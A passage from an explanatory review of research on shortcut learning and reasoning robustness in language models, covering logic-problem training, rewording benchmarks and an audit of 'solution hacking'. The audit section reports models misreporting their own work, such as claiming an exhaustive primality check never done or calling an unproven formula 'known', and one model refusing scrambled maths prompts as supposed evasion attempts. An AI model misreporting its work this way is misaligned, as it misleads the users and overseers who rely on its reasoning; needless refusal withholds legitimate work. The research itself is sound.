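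r2 also doubles the training data, because every problem gains a partner. To control for this, Vompa and Tammet halved the number of original problems in one version. With the other two changes in place, accuracy on label-priority problems was 76.9% without pairs, 85.1% with pairs and the same total number of problems, and 85.2% with pairs and twice as many problems. The gain therefore seems to come from the pairing. However, each figure is an average of only three runs, and the gain varied widely between them.

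### Deeper networks and longer proofs

With all three changes in place, Vompa and Tammet increased the number of layers from 8 to 128. Direct answers caught up with chain of thought on proofs no longer than those in training. These are the label-priority results:

| Layers | Direct, up to 6 steps (%) | Chain of thought, up to 6 steps (%) | Direct, 7 to 12 steps (%) | Chain of thought, 7 to 12 steps (%) |
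|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 48 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 76.2 | 93.9 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

On proofs of 7 to 12 steps, which did not occur in training, chain of thought kept an advantage of about five percentage points even at 128 layers. When the problems also had up to 60 adjectives, twice the training limit, the deepest network scored 78.0% directly and 83.0% with a chain of thought. The one exception was rule-priority problems with both more adjectives and longer proofs, where the network scored 88.9% directly and 81.0% with a chain of thought.

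Deeper networks scored higher only with the corrective objective. Without that objective, networks of 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 65.6%, 53.9% and 61.6%, respectively, on label-priority problems of up to six steps.

These results weaken one reading of the earlier BERT experiment, that a network trained on examples of logic will always rely on statistical cues. A network that scores 100% on problems from a different generator is unlikely to be relying on cues specific to its training data. But it may not be using plain forward chaining. Zhang and colleagues' handwritten parameters needed about one layer per step, whereas the trained networks needed 48 layers before their direct answers reliably matched chain of thought on label-priority proofs of up to six steps. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge this gap and suggest that the networks may combine forward chaining with merging rules into new ones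 (A gives B and B gives C, so A gives C).

They also tried to improve their best chain-of-thought models with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It made no meaningful difference on unfamiliar distributions, whether the reward covered only the final answer or each step as well. This is weak evidence against process rewards, because the models were already over 95% accurate on most of the problems within the training limits.

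### Training on proofs

The corrective objective uses written proofs to improve direct answers. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) asked in *Reasoning in Transformers* whether training on proofs would stop a model from using the cues at all. They tried two ways of training BART, a pre-trained language model similar in size to BERT that can also generate text.

The first version, WP-BART, wrote a whole proof followed by "true" or "false". The second, SIP-BART, wrote only the next rule to apply. A conventional program then applied the rule, added the conclusion to the problem and passed the updated problem back to the model. If the rule did not apply, the program passed the problem back unchanged.

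| Training data | Test data | BERT, answers only (%) | WP-BART, whole proofs (%) | SIP-BART, single steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 98.5 | 84.5 | 99.99 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 84.7 | 75.2 | 99.99 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 98.6 | 93.9 | 99.98 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 75.0 | 80.6 | 99.87 |

SIP-BART worked almost perfectly on every distribution. A likely reason is that the model had to learn which rule to apply next, and the cue, the number of rules, is of little use for predicting that. The program also kept track of what the model had already proved, so the model had a much easier problem than BERT's. Splitting the proofs into steps produced nearly four million training examples, and Enström and colleagues mention this extra data as probably part of the explanation.

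WP-BART had learned a different cue. In the rule-priority data, problems with longer proofs more often have the answer "false", and the version trained on label-priority data answered "false" too often as the number of steps grew. On six-step rule-priority problems it scored 76.5%, about the same as answering "false" every time would have, and it recognised only 3% of the true queries.

Enström and colleagues conclude that training on whole proofs is not enough to avoid shortcuts. The evidence is limited, because WP-BART also did worse than BERT on its own training distribution, which means it had not learned the task well. The researchers suggest that the long records of failed proofs for false queries may have been hard to learn from. Vompa and Tammet's networks, which also learned to write whole derivations, did much better.

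### Generated questions about causes

Some generated questions about causal effects also contain unplanned cues. Jin and colleagues released CLADDER in 2023, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causal effects from randomly chosen causal models. Researchers have used it widely to test whether language models can reason about causes. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that many CLADDER questions have much simpler solutions.

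One type of question gives the probability of an outcome with and without some condition, and asks whether imposing the condition would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two probabilities in the text nearly always gives the right answer, even though this method can fail. In the warehouse example, it led to the false conclusion that painting shelves red would cause failures. The generator evidently produces few such cases. In another type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question says "affect" or "not affect".

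Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, a few of its probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". It answered 87% of the questions correctly. They also fine-tuned four open language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models' accuracy started at 52% to 64%, passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000.

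Clarke and colleagues did not test whether those gains would persist on questions without the surface cues. The closest evidence comes from CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions with abstract variable names. The four models scored about 50% on it before fine-tuning, which is chance, and 59% to 72% after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLADDER examples, so part of the gain transferred. But the random forest, which used only surface features, scored 79%. The two sets of questions probably share some cues, and the fine-tuned models may have relied on those rather than on any ability to reason about causes.

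Clarke and colleagues tested five leading commercial models, which they had not fine-tuned, on questions with text removed. Removing the background conditions and the description of the causal model lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Removing some or all of the probabilities makes the answer impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers take this as a sign that the models are probably not doing formal causal reasoning.

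This doesn't quite follow. A model that reasons correctly with all the information may still guess well without it, because the story alone often indicates the direction of the effect. The test shows that the questions do not require causal reasoning, but it can't show how a model answers the complete question. Questions in which the simple comparison gives the wrong answer would be a better test.

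### Detecting shortcut examples from gradients

All of these methods require someone to identify a cue or know how to write a proof. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, tried to detect training examples that encourage shortcuts by looking at how each example changes the network. An example's gradient gives the parameter adjustment that would most quickly reduce the error on that example.

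They propose two signs that an example encourages a shortcut. One is that its gradient points in a different direction from the average gradient on a separate validation set, in which the shortcut does not work. They measure this by the cosine similarity A, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The other is that a large share R of the gradient comes from the final answer and not from the reasoning before it. With the settings they used, the score is

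S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5),

and the example counts in training with weight e^(−3S). An example with A = 0.4 and R = 0.4 has a score of 0 and keeps its full weight. One with A = −0.1 and R = 0.7 has a score of 0.6, so its weight falls to about 0.17.

When A is below 0.3, the method also removes the part of the gradient that lies along the validation gradient. This makes sense if that part points opposite to the validation gradient, but when A is between 0 and 0.3, the method removes the part that would have helped.

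Cao and colleagues tested this on a network of 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In one, the network had to say whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check whether a is at least 5. On problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy over the three tasks rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9% with the full method. Reducing the weights alone gave 40.1%, and editing the gradients alone 40.5%.

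The gain is large, but the set-up is unusual. In training, 70% of the examples followed the shortcut rule and 30% followed the true one. If this means that the shortcut rule determined the labels for that 70%, then 6 + 2 was labelled "at least 10", and a network that learned the shortcut had learned the rule behind most of its labels. In ordinary shortcut learning, the labels are correct and the cue happens to match them.

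The method also needs validation examples that follow the true rule. Cao and colleagues used 500 and did not compare the method with simply training on those examples. It was no better at detecting shortcut examples than the much simpler method of flagging every example on which the network was very confident. Its F1 score, which combines how many shortcut examples it finds with how many of its detections are correct, was 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for the simpler method.

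### From controlled data to large language models

The strongest evidence in these experiments comes from training the same network twice, with and without a cue. BERT's results on balanced data show that it had used the number of rules, and that it learned something more general when that cue was less informative. Nobody can run this comparison on a large commercial model, because training one twice would cost too much and outsiders do not know what text it learned from. For example, recent reasoning models score over 90% on CLADDER, and Clarke and colleagues suspect that their training data included CLADDER questions. That is plausible because the questions have been public since 2023, but the models have also become more capable since then.

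Most researchers can run these experiments only by fine-tuning existing models. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on questions about what characters in a story believe, using a dataset with known shortcuts. Accuracy on similar questions rose, but the models generalised worse, and another language model rated their written reasoning lower than that of the same models without fine-tuning. The shortcuts also reversed the ranking of the training methods, so a developer who relied on this dataset would have chosen the wrong method.

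This shows that shortcuts in fine-tuning data can affect a model that already knows a lot, but it doesn't show which shortcuts the model had beforehand. The results for BERT also don't predict how later models behave. When Vompa and Tammet gave the same kind of logic problems to open models of about 30 billion parameters, the accuracy of direct answers fell to chance on label-priority problems with two or more steps. With a chain of thought, one model, Qwen 3, scored over 90% on both label-priority and rule-priority problems.

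Pre-training can also introduce cues that are not in the generated data. Some of SIP-BART's rare errors came from confusing synonyms. It wrote "courageous" where a rule said "fearless", and it declared a query about "cute" proved after deriving "adorable". In the logic task, these words are unrelated symbols. BART had learned to associate them from ordinary text during pre-training, so checking the statistics of the generated problems would not have revealed the association.

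## Tests that reword a problem without changing its logic

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model on data that lacks a suspected cue, but they can change the questions they give it. Suppose Priya buys four pens at $3 each and pays with $20. Her change is $8. It is still $8 if Tom buys four mugs instead, and if the price rises to $4, the change is $4. A system that uses only the structure of the problem (multiply the price by the number of items, then subtract from the payment) will get all three versions right. If a model gets the first right and the others wrong, and the others are no harder, something besides that structure must have helped it with the first. Most of the disagreement about these tests is over whether the changed versions are harder.

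### What has to stay the same

Replacing 4 pens at $3 each with 47 pens at $38 each doesn't change the logic of a problem, but it makes a model, like a person, more likely to get the multiplication wrong. The arithmetic therefore has to be about equally hard in every version.

A rewording can also add a step. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave school problems new stories while keeping their numbers and answers. In one version, a shopper spends all but $11 of his $1,100. In another, a shopper ends up with 1% of her $1,100, so the model first has to work out that 1% is $11. The answer to both is 1,088 items, but models often did worse on the second version.

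Rewording can also affect results by making a problem clearer. One original question asks what Watson earned in April from a weekly wage and bonus, without saying how many weeks to count. Models did better on a rewritten version that specifies four weeks.

The answers to the original and reworded problems must also be in a comparable form. A program that searches for a number after a set phrase will mark a correct answer wrong if the model puts the number elsewhere. Singh and colleagues added a language model as a second grader because fixed rules had missed some valid answers.

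Some experiments deliberately break these conditions, so they are not rewordings in this sense. Chen and colleagues altered the arithmetic, which changed the rule that determines the answer, and removing a hint from a prompt changes the information the model has.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in the blanks to make 50 variants of each question, which they arranged as 50 sets of 100. They tested 25 models, from open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview.

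Most models did worse on the variants. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was near the top of the range of scores on the 50 sets of variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original questions had leaked into the models' training data. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

Scores also varied between sets, with a gap between best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. A solver with a fixed 80% chance of getting each question right would typically have best and worst scores about 18 points apart over 50 sets of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues found the variation concerning because every set requires the same reasoning steps, but it shows little beyond the fact that the models make mistakes.

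Further versions added clauses to the problem. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An extra clause cuts the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. Another then takes 25% off bills over $10, which lowers it to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause. These versions lengthen the problem rather than reword it, and any solver that makes occasional mistakes will do worse on longer problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster than the number of steps grew, which random mistakes alone would not explain. The added clauses also introduce thresholds and percentages, so harder steps might explain the faster drop.

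The largest falls in accuracy came from adding clauses that had no bearing on the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on questions like this fell by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, and considerably even for o1-preview. Giving the models eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause did not generally help, although a few weaker models improved a lot.

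This result is the study's best evidence of a shortcut. Most school problems require every number they give, so a model can do well by finding a use for each one, but that habit fails when a number is irrelevant. Someone might also take the question to mean that small kiwis don't count, because people rarely mention a detail for no reason. But that reading would not explain very well why accuracy fell by 65% across a whole set of such questions.

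Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised from these results that current models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training data.

### Why 50 variants are not 50 questions

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the main comparison on 20 of the 25 models. Their main objection is that variants of the same question are not statistically independent. A model that can't handle percentages will fail nearly all 50 variants of a percentage question, and after the first few failures the rest add almost no information. Similarly, weighing 100 people 50 times each gives 5,000 readings but still a sample of 100 people.

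This matters more when a model's results on the variants of a question are more alike. If their correlation is 0.5, then 5,000 variants, at 50 per question, give only about as much information as 5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or 196, independent questions. Each question also has only one original, which a model may get right by luck, and writing more variants doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

Długosz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounts for each question's own difficulty when estimating whether the variants are harder than the original. They fitted it 2,000 times to random selections of the questions, always keeping the versions of a question together. Eight of the 20 models tested performed significantly differently on the variants at the usual 5% level.

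| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Change (points) | p-value | p-value after correction | Other prompts with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | −20.3 | <0.001 | <0.001 | Both in ordinary language |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | −8.5 | 0.025 | 0.432 | None |
| Gemma 7B (instruction-tuned) | 31.0 | 22.8 | −8.2 | 0.043 | 0.588 | None |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | −7.9 | 0.024 | 0.432 | None |
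| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | −7.6 | 0.013 | 0.250 | Simple code, barely |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | −7.6 | 0.026 | 0.432 | None |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | −7.0 | 0.030 | 0.443 | Simple ordinary language |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | −6.9 | 0.042 | 0.588 | None |

Even if rewording had no effect, about one model in 20 would reach significance at the 5% level by chance, so the correction adjusts for the number of tests. After the correction, only phi-2 remains significant.

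The other 19 models may still be affected. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. This looks like a real effect, but the evidence is weaker than 19 separate experiments would provide, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happen to be slightly easier than their variants, all the models' scores will fall together.

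The originals do seem to be easier in that their numbers tend to be smaller. Długosz and colleagues compared the two sets and found a clear shift towards larger numbers in the variants, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly". The share of numbers below a given size is up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

To see whether this affected the scores, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question containing 44, 58 and 5 has a total of about 4.1, and making one of its numbers ten times larger adds 1. With the original prompt, a higher total was associated with more errors in four of the eight models. After they controlled for this total, four of the eight effects were no longer significant.

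The last column of the table comes from another experiment. The original prompt shows eight worked solutions in a standard wording. Długosz and colleagues rewrote these in four ways: in ordinary language, in ordinary language under fixed headings, as simple Python code, and as Python code with the same headings. In the code versions, the computer does the calculation. For five of the eight models, the difference between the original problems and their variants was not significant under any of the four rewritten prompts.

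With simple code, phi-2's accuracy on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, slightly above its 63.0% on the originals. It could evidently set up most of these problems correctly but was getting the sums wrong, so the largest effect in the re-evaluation seems to come mainly from arithmetic errors.

Some of the other cases are less clear. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer under the two ordinary-language prompts, and its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% and 16%, so it had little room to fall further on the variants. Its results with code, where it did slightly better on the variants, are more useful. Gemma 2 9B still lost 5.5 points under one of the prompts, but the drop was not significant. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find for the original effect in this model and Mathstral was that the models were repeating patterns from their training.

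The re-evaluation shows that the differences from changing names and numbers are too small and too mixed in their causes to support a general conclusion about whether language models reason. It did not cover added clauses or irrelevant ones, so it has no bearing on the kiwi results. It also left out GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-mini, o1-preview and Phi-3-small.

### New stories with the same numbers

Singh and colleagues avoided the problem of larger numbers by keeping the numbers in each question the same. For example, a question about a plague that infects people might become one about a rumour that spreads. They tested 14 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also rewrote questions from two existing sets of variants, the one by Mirzadeh and colleagues and GSM-Plus, which mixes rephrasing, new numbers, changed operations and irrelevant sentences.

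| Change to the original question | Average fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 1.2 |
| New names and numbers | 2.4 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| GSM-Plus changes | 5.4 |
| New names and numbers, then a new story | 8.3 |
| GSM-Plus changes, then a new story | 13.5 |

New stories lowered the scores of all 14 models by a statistically significant amount. GPT-5's score, for example, fell 2.6 points with a new story alone and 9.1 points when the new story was added to the GSM-Plus changes.

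However, the way Singh and colleagues chose the questions probably exaggerates these falls. They gave each rewritten question to three other models. If all three models agreed, the researchers treated the question as possibly too easy and kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. In a stricter setting, they removed every question that all three models had answered correctly, and the average score was about 28% lower than on the original questions.

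Keeping only the rewritten questions that some models get wrong can make accuracy appear to fall even when rewording has no effect on average. Suppose 90 of 100 rewritten questions are clear and 10 are confusing. Every model has a 99% chance of answering a clear question correctly and a 60% chance on a confusing one, so its average accuracy is about 95%, the same as on the original questions. If we keep only the questions that at least one of three models gets wrong, about three clear questions and eight confusing ones remain. A fourth model will score about 70% on these, an apparent drop of 25 points from its score on the originals.

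Human reviewers checked every question that Singh and colleagues released and rated fewer than 3% below standard. This check removes faulty questions but leaves in valid ones that are harder, such as the question about the shopper with 1% of her money left.

The same checks turned up better evidence of memorisation. Some rewrites had changed the numbers by mistake, but models sometimes still gave the old answer, which they would have had no reason to produce if they had worked through the new question. Singh and colleagues do not say how often this happened. They also tried their method on three sets of non-mathematical questions. Scores fell by 5% on a set from 2022, negligibly on one from 2024 and not at all on one from November 2025. This fits memorisation, since older questions have had longer to leak into training data, but the sets differ in many other ways.

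### A scale of increasing changes

In August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) changed the same 100 school problems by increasing amounts. The study generated 5,673 altered questions and kept the 4,473 that passed automatic checks of their numbers and meaning. The next table shows four models' accuracy, with more weight on questions whose text changed more.

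| Change | o4-mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) | Phi-4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Extra background text | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |

Golsefid counts a model as collapsing when its accuracy falls below 80% of its starting level. No model collapsed under paraphrase or layout changes, and only GPT-4o mini collapsed when irrelevant sentences were added. The threshold is lenient, since o4-mini could fall from 98% to 79% without counting as collapsed, but the two stronger models in the table lost very little accuracy.

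The results for irrelevant sentences suggest that the kiwi error had become less common by the time of these models. The comparison is indirect, because the inserted sentences only had to be plausible and on topic, whereas the kiwi clauses were written to look relevant to the sum. Language models also did part of the checking.

All four models did much worse when the prompt contained conflicting instructions or the question had an impossible premise. When the premise was impossible, three of them pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic. These changes alter what a good answer would be, so they don't test rewording, but the tendency to calculate anyway resembles the one in the kiwi example.

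### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, in 13 ways that leave the mathematics unchanged. Some changes insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers, or replace words with others defined in the prompt. Others reverse the words, mix two problems together letter by letter, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. A program can always recover the original text, and the prompt includes instructions for undoing any change that needs decoding.

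GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Open models lost far more, up to 54% on average, and some scored zero on certain changes.

Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get round its rules. The average counts a refusal as a wrong answer, though it doesn't show how the model would have solved the problem.

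The open models' failures are also hard to interpret. The mathematics is no harder, but the model must first restore the text, which language models are poorly suited to do because they read text in chunks of several letters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on 2024 problems written back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when the same text ran up and down the columns. The lost points are probably decoding errors, since the mathematics was the same. The benchmark's accuracy score covers only the final answer, so it doesn't distinguish a model that restored the problem but failed to solve it from one that never restored it.

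Length is another complication, because a model also failed a question if it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes). On one type of scrambling, Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model, wrote 27,000 tokens on average and answered every question wrong.

Golikov and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without scrambling. They put several ordinary problems into one prompt and scored only the last. All five open models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on a problem when it followed others. In the models whose internal activity they measured, the middle and later layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while solving the last one. The earlier problems may have distracted the models, but the researchers did not alter the attention to see whether accuracy recovered. A model that solves a problem alone but fails it after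 three others is unlikely to be relying on a cue in the problem's wording, since the wording is the same in both cases.

### The newest models

The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 18 models on simple questions in groups of four. Each of the 136 groups has one original question and three variants, which change such things as the names, the order of the clauses or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times.

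GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time, Gemini 4 Neon 96.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%. On a stricter score, which measures how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on all four attempts (16 out of 16), they scored 92.4%, 85.8% and 73.7% respectively.

Among the 12 best models, originals and variants were about equally hard, with a difference of at most 4.5 points. Reliance on the original wording would have made the variants harder, so these failures mostly do not fit that explanation. This comparison is fairer than Singh and colleagues' because Kelly and colleagues chose both originals and variants that had made at least one earlier model fail. They also wrote the originals themselves, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them.

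The models also don't seem to lack whole skills. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions in a group were unrelated, it would get 77.4% of the groups entirely right, and it actually got 80.5%. Failing one question is therefore only a weak sign that it will fail the others. But different models tend to fail the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant got 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions got only 11 in total. Something in it is probably misleading or difficult, but these figures don't show which.

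Over half of the questions include an image, and misreading it accounts for about 73% of wrong answers. Accuracy also depends on how much the model reasons. On mathematical and symbolic questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score was 97.5% at its high reasoning setting and 55.1% at the low one. A model can therefore have a sound method and still apply it unreliably when it reasons too little.

About 8% of the wrong answers look like shortcuts. In these, the model either solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. They make up less than 1% of all the answers, but only some of the questions could have produced this kind of error. Another language model classified the errors, so the classification is approximate.

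Kelly and colleagues also provide a human comparison, which earlier work lacked. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that the scores of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names changed, but did not test any children. When people answered the original questions in *Humanity's First Exam* with pen and paper, they were right 90.8% of the time, and a reviewer attributed every mistake to the person rather than the question. Occasional mistakes on easy problems therefore don't rule out knowing how to solve them.

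### Cues that survive rewording

Like any test for shortcuts, a rewording test rules out only the cues it changes. Replacing names and numbers keeps the sentence order, the number of clauses, and phrases such as "how much change". A model could use those phrases to match the question to a familiar template and get all 50 variants right.

The reverse test keeps the wording and changes the logic. *Humanity's First Exam* does this with altered puzzles that still look like familiar riddles but have different answers. Researchers need both kinds of test because a program that answers "$8" to any question about shopping would still be right if the names in the example of Priya's pens changed, but wrong if the price did.

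It is also hard to know which changes move a problem outside the training distribution when a language model was trained on much of the internet. A school problem with new names may resemble the training data about as closely as the original does.

### Predicting which answers will survive

In the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a competition that opened in 2026, entrants try to predict which answers are fragile without having to test every rewording (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*). They receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change, such as rephrasing, renaming, typing errors or irrelevant information. They must predict whether the model will still be right on most of the altered versions, and may use its internal activity to do so.

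The organisers tried two simple methods on one 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe of the model's internal activity was right 58% of the time, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so it may be no better than chance. A method based on the model's confidence while it wrote its reasoning was right 69% of the time, with a margin of about 10 points.

The organisers also give examples of large falls in strong models. GPT-5.2 went from 100% to 60% on one rephrased problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 60% to 30% on another with typing errors. They picked these examples to show that the method can find failures, so we can't tell from them how common such failures are. Gemini was also already unreliable on its problem, and if each figure came from ten attempts, a fall from six right answers to three could easily be chance.

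A drop in accuracy on altered problems counts as evidence only if it is larger than faulty problems could cause. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), one language model wrote new versions of problems, and three others checked each one by solving it again. A hand audit found that 29 of 30 versions were genuine. If one version in 30 is faulty, even a perfect solver could appear to lose about three percentage points.

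Štefánik and colleagues plan to leave out unclear cases, such as problems that a model solves only some of the time. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but a method that does well in the competition may do worse on ordinary problems, many of which are unclear in this way.

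## Audits of written derivations

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s gets the right answer, 1/4. The same method wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4. A teacher who marks only the answers will miss the fault until a question like 12/24 comes up, but one who reads the working can see it immediately. Researchers can audit a language model's written solutions in the same way. *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, which a group at the Chinese company Alibaba published in August 2026, reports an audit of several thousand solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

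### The definition of solution hacking

The researchers call a solution a hack if it reaches the right answer but, at an essential step, uses a strategy that experts would not accept as a substitute for the ability the problem tests. They apply three criteria. The shortcut must replace a step that is central to the problem, so guessing a minor intermediate value does not count. It must bypass the ability being tested, so a valid method that differs from the reference solution is not a hack. The working must also fail to establish the answer, for instance by showing only that a candidate answer meets some of the conditions.

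Testing a candidate answer can pass or fail an audit depending on its role in the derivation. One model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that this is 81% thallium, and stopped without calculating the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so its working doesn't rule them out. In a clean solution to a similar problem, the model derived an equation for the metal's mass from the data before trying iron. It then checked every condition and used the equation to exclude the alternatives.

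Some hacks are more blatant. One model was asked for the longest possible tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It stated a formula as "known", checked it for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted 1,038 into it. Another model wrote "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before proposing a candidate.

A solution can be a hack without containing a false step, so checking each step is a poor way to find hacks. The researchers ran a step checker on 109 hacked and 117 clean solutions, all with right answers. It passed 14.7% of the hacks and found fault with 53.0% of the clean solutions, usually over small slips. (They put its precision, the share of its flags that were really hacks, at about 42%, but these figures imply about 60% on this sample.)

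### Expert labels and model judges

To build a reference set, the researchers collected 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in the three subjects. Twenty-one experts with PhDs labelled them as hacked or clean without seeing any earlier verdict. Only one expert labelled each solution and later reviewed that label, so the study does not show how often two experts would agree. The experts also found that about 3% of the problems were faulty.

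The researchers then built a panel of judges from the same three models. Each judge reads the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the majority decides. No model judges its own solution, so when a panel member wrote it, the other two must both call it a hack for it to count as one. A separate check compares the final answer with the correct answer and accepts numbers within 5%, which makes a lucky guess more likely to count as right.

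The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions. A judge that called every solution clean would have agreed with them on 64.8%, because the experts called only 35.2% of the solutions hacks. The panel did much better than this baseline in mathematics (79.6% against 54.1%) but slightly worse in chemistry (64.9% against 67.0%).

Auditing is difficult partly because a judge may have to redo the work to detect that the model skipped it. One model wrote that it had checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An earlier version of the judge accepted the claim, but an expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

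### How often the judges flagged solutions

The panel flagged 2.2% of 603 solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. The two harder groups make up the main set of 3,528 solutions by eleven models.

These rates include solutions with wrong answers, although a hack, by definition, has a right answer. The next table separates solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones for seven of the models.

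| Model | Right answers (%) | All solutions flagged (%) | Right answers flagged (%) | Both right and flagged, as a share of all solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 10.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 8.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 38.2 | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 50.3 | 28.8 | 4.5 |
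| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 60.4 | 44.1 | 4.4 |

Across all eleven models, between 3.6% and 10.9% of solutions were both right and flagged. Most of GPT-4.1's flagged solutions were failed guesses, and only about 7% had the right answer. So flags probably become more common on harder problems partly because models get stuck on them more often and then guess.

The share of right answers that the panel flagged ranges from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. This is the most relevant figure for anyone reading a benchmark score. The 44.1% is uncertain because only about 32 of GPT-4.1's roughly 320 solutions reached the right answer, and the panel flagged about 14 of those. The next highest share is 28.8%.

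The researchers also compared successive versions of three model families on 289 problems. The share of solutions flagged fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 39.1% for 5.2 and 37.0% for 5.4. It fell from 20.7% for Gemini Pro 2.5 to 14.9% for 3 and 13.4% for 3.1. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 43.2% in 4.6 and 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. The last declines for GPT and Gemini could be due to chance, but the overall declines are too large for that. The percentages can't be compared between families, because each family had a different judge and some judges are much stricter than others. On the same sample of solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% and Claude flagged 25.8%.

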